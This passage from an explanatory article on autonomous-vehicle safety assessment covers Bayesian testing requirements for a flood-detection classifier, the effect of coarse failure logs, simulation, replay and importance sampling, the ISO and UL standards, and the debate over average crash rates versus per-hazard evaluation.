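| Belief before road tests | Floods needed with no misses | Floods needed with one miss |
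|---|---|---|
| None (the classical calculation) | 300 | 473 |
| 90% sure that the classifier meets the goal | 76 | 992 |
| 10% sure that it does | 517 | 1,430 |

A well-founded belief in the classifier reduces the testing needed by three quarters, as long as testing produces no misses. A single miss greatly increases the testing needed because it changes the least favourable prior. Under the new prior, a classifier that meets the goal would almost never miss, so the miss is strong evidence of a bad classifier.

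Zhao and colleagues give a similar comparison for deaths. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million if there is 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that prior confidence is 10%.

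Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple backup system that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A backup that stops the car could qualify, but it helps with a flood only if something triggers it, and the trigger would normally be the classifier whose reliability is in doubt.

Engineers can also use the method to calculate how many more miles a car must drive after a software change. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than for the old version because the calculation includes no direct prior belief about the new version, only a belief about how the two compare. The same calculation applies when a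 company moves an unchanged car to another city.

### What a log leaves out

These calculations count failures without distinguishing between them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what happens when a log records that a classifier failed but not how. Their example is a monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. It can fail through a false positive (a false alarm) or a false negative (a missed detection). If these have probabilities $P$ and $Q$ per decision, a log with $k_1$ false positives and $k_2$ false negatives in $n$ decisions has a likelihood proportional to

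$$P^{k_1} Q^{k_2} (1-P-Q)^{n-k_1-k_2}$$

A log that gives only the total number of failures, $k$, has a likelihood proportional to $(P+Q)^k(1-P-Q)^{n-k}$. The study applies conservative Bayesian inference to both kinds of log and compares how much failure-free operation is needed with each before an assessor can be 95% confident in a limit on $P+Q$.

Whether the log records the type of error makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can matter a great deal after one. If the assessor assumes only that the total failure rate can't be zero, and the log shows which type occurred, no amount of clean operation restores the 95% confidence. This is because the least favourable prior can give a good monitor zero probability of making that type of error, so a single example proves that the monitor is bad. If the log omits the type, the failure doesn't prove this, and a finite amount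 of clean operation is enough. If the assessor also assumes that neither type can be rarer than one in $10^{15}$, the requirement is finite with either log. But in one case the assessor needs about $10^{13}$ further clean decisions with the detailed log, a thousand times as many as with the other log.

An assessor who works cautiously from a coarse log can therefore be too optimistic. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures and using the lowest.

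Their main model assumes that decisions are independent, that conditions are stable and that every failure is correctly identified in the log. It applies only while the software and surroundings do not change significantly. They also relax the independence assumption and find that, if the assessor has any doubt about it, confidence rises at first as decisions without failures accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

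The numbers are illustrative, and the gap is so large partly because the method always uses the worst prior. The study gives developers a strong reason to record the type of every error, but it doesn't show that any company's published safety claims are wrong by similar factors. For floods, the choice of cases matters at least as much as recording error types. $P$ and $Q$ are shares of all decisions, so rare floods barely affect them, and the assessor would need to analyse flood approaches separately.

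### Substitutes for waiting

Most developers cannot wait for hundreds of natural floods, so they look for faster sources of evidence. Each source replaces some part of the real conditions with a substitute, and the quality of the evidence depends on how closely the substitute matches what it replaces.

Simulation can produce a million floods overnight, enough for engineers to measure the miss rate on simulated water very precisely. To claim a rate below 1% on real water, they must also show that the real and simulated rates differ by less than about a percentage point. If they compare only hits and misses, that takes hundreds of real floods, which simulation was meant to avoid. They can get more information from each real flood by recreating it in the simulator and comparing the classifier's probabilities frame by frame. Good agreement would support using the simulator for similar floods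 but not for very different ones. Zhao and colleagues count failure-free simulation as a reason for higher prior confidence, which seems reasonable, since it then reduces the road testing required without replacing it.

In a staged test, the car approaches real water on a closed course. The sensors, brakes and wet surface are real, so engineers don't have to trust a simulator's images or physics. They have to assume instead that the staged floods represent natural ones. Suppose they make 60 approaches at each of five flooded sites, and results at the same site have a correlation of 0.5 (invented figures). The 300 approaches then carry about as much information as

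$$\frac{300}{1 + 59 \times 0.5} \approx 10$$

independent ones. With no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 26%, not 1%. Building more sites helps far more than repeating runs at the same ones.

Replay feeds recorded sensor data to new software. The images are real, and a developer with 300 recorded floods can test every software version on them in an afternoon, so developers don't have to restart their count of tests after each change. This works only if they don't train the software on the recordings or keep adjusting it until it passes.

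Replay also becomes less reliable once the new software acts differently from the old. If the new software would have braked earlier, the camera would have recorded different images from then on, and traffic might have reacted. This can matter a lot, as it did for the driving models that planned most turns correctly on recorded frames but failed many when they had to drive them. Engineers therefore have to reconstruct what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Schwall and colleagues, who did this for driverless cars on public roads and modelled how other road users might have responded. Engineers need a similar reconstruction even to count false alarms, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't show whether the car needed to brake. A flood is easier to reconstruct than a busy junction because water doesn't react to a car, but engineers still have to model the traffic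 behind.

Falsification, the search for dangerous cases, finds failures quickly but doesn't show how common they are. *Importance sampling* can. It deliberately simulates difficult cases too often, then gives each failure a weight equal to the case's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose one flood in 1,000 is murky and unlit, and engineers make half of 1,000 simulated floods like that. If the classifier misses 50 of these and none of the others, each miss has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and the estimated miss rate is

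$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.01\%$$

Ordinary sampling would need an average of 10,000 simulated floods to find one such miss. But if one real flood in 100 is murky and unlit, the true rate is ten times the estimate. (All these figures are invented.) The method therefore depends on realistic frequencies as well as realistic images, and its estimate leaves out any kind of flood that the simulator can't produce.

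### What the standards require

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one from the US standards body UL cover most of this topic for road vehicles.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (June 2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The cause may be a performance insufficiency, such as a classifier that misses murky water, or an insufficient specification, such as a rule to slow for a flood when the car should stop. Developers identify the conditions that trigger these hazards, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and evaluate that risk in known and unknown scenarios. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO had a revision at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

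*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, first and current edition, 2024) adapts ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262 series on component faults to AI in road vehicles. It covers the choice of metrics and thresholds, virtual and physical testing, and what to do after retraining. According to its introduction, AI varies and changes too much for anyone to write detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to build a safety argument for their own system.

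UL 4600 applies the same idea to a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. The developer writes a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Compliance with the ISO standards can form part of the case. Philip Koopman, an engineer who worked on the first edition, is quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* as saying, "We're not standardizing the product". The latest edition, the third, added driverless trucks in March 2023.

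UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 do not appear to set a numerical limit on classifier error or calibration. UL states that UL 4600 has no pass-or-fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. ISO/PAS 8800 discusses quantitative targets, but its introduction rules out setting them as general requirements. Judging by its published scope and contents, ISO 21448 leaves the acceptance criteria to the developer.

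A single number is unlikely to suit both a delivery robot and a truck. But without one, a developer could set the error limit as a share of all approaches instead of a share of floods, and a reviewer would have to notice that. Koopman and the law professor William Widen also point out that US law has not required car makers to follow the industry's own safety standards.

### Average crash rate or each hazard?

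Even perfect records would leave open how safe the machine has to be. One view is that it should be in service once it crashes less than human drivers. The best argument for this is that, during any delay, people are injured every day in crashes that a safer driver would have avoided. An average crash rate also reflects every hazard on the road, including those nobody thought to test. Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, or 55 fewer, which implies that its fleet had about three where human drivers would have had 58. The company estimates that its fleet now prevents one such crash every eight days. Anyone who would keep that fleet off the road until it handled every flood correctly has to justify the injuries it would have prevented.

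Koopman and Widen (2024), by contrast, argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a driverless car should not only be at least as safe as a human driver on average, but also perform acceptably on each known hazard. An average can improve while the risk moves to people who never chose it. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. The law doesn't offset harm this way either, since a good record doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone.

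They also doubt the averages. The death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest, so a comparison with the wrong roads could hide a large difference. A car's automatic emergency braking might account for its whole advantage over older cars, even if its driving software made it less safe. A faulty update can also cause a cluster of severe crashes that no earlier average would have predicted.

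Averages are weakest as evidence about deaths because deaths are much rarer than serious injuries. Koopman and Widen cite a US average of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over all of Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026.

Testing each hazard separately can reject a car that rarely fails. Suppose a regulator lists 50 hazards and requires a car to get through 300 encounters with each without a failure. A car that fails once in 10,000 encounters on average would have a 78% chance of failing at least one of the tests. The list would also omit hazards that nobody had foreseen.

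Before a machine enters service, it has driven too few miles to give a useful crash rate, so the first decision must be based mainly on evidence about how it handles particular hazards. A developer can then start with a small fleet and expand it as safe miles accumulate, which limits the harm if that evidence was wrong. Later, a regulator can let a fleet with a good average safety record continue while keeping it away from a hazard it handles badly, as California did with freeways. This restricts service little if the hazard stays in known places or comes with forecast weather, but some floods occur in unexpected places without a forecast.
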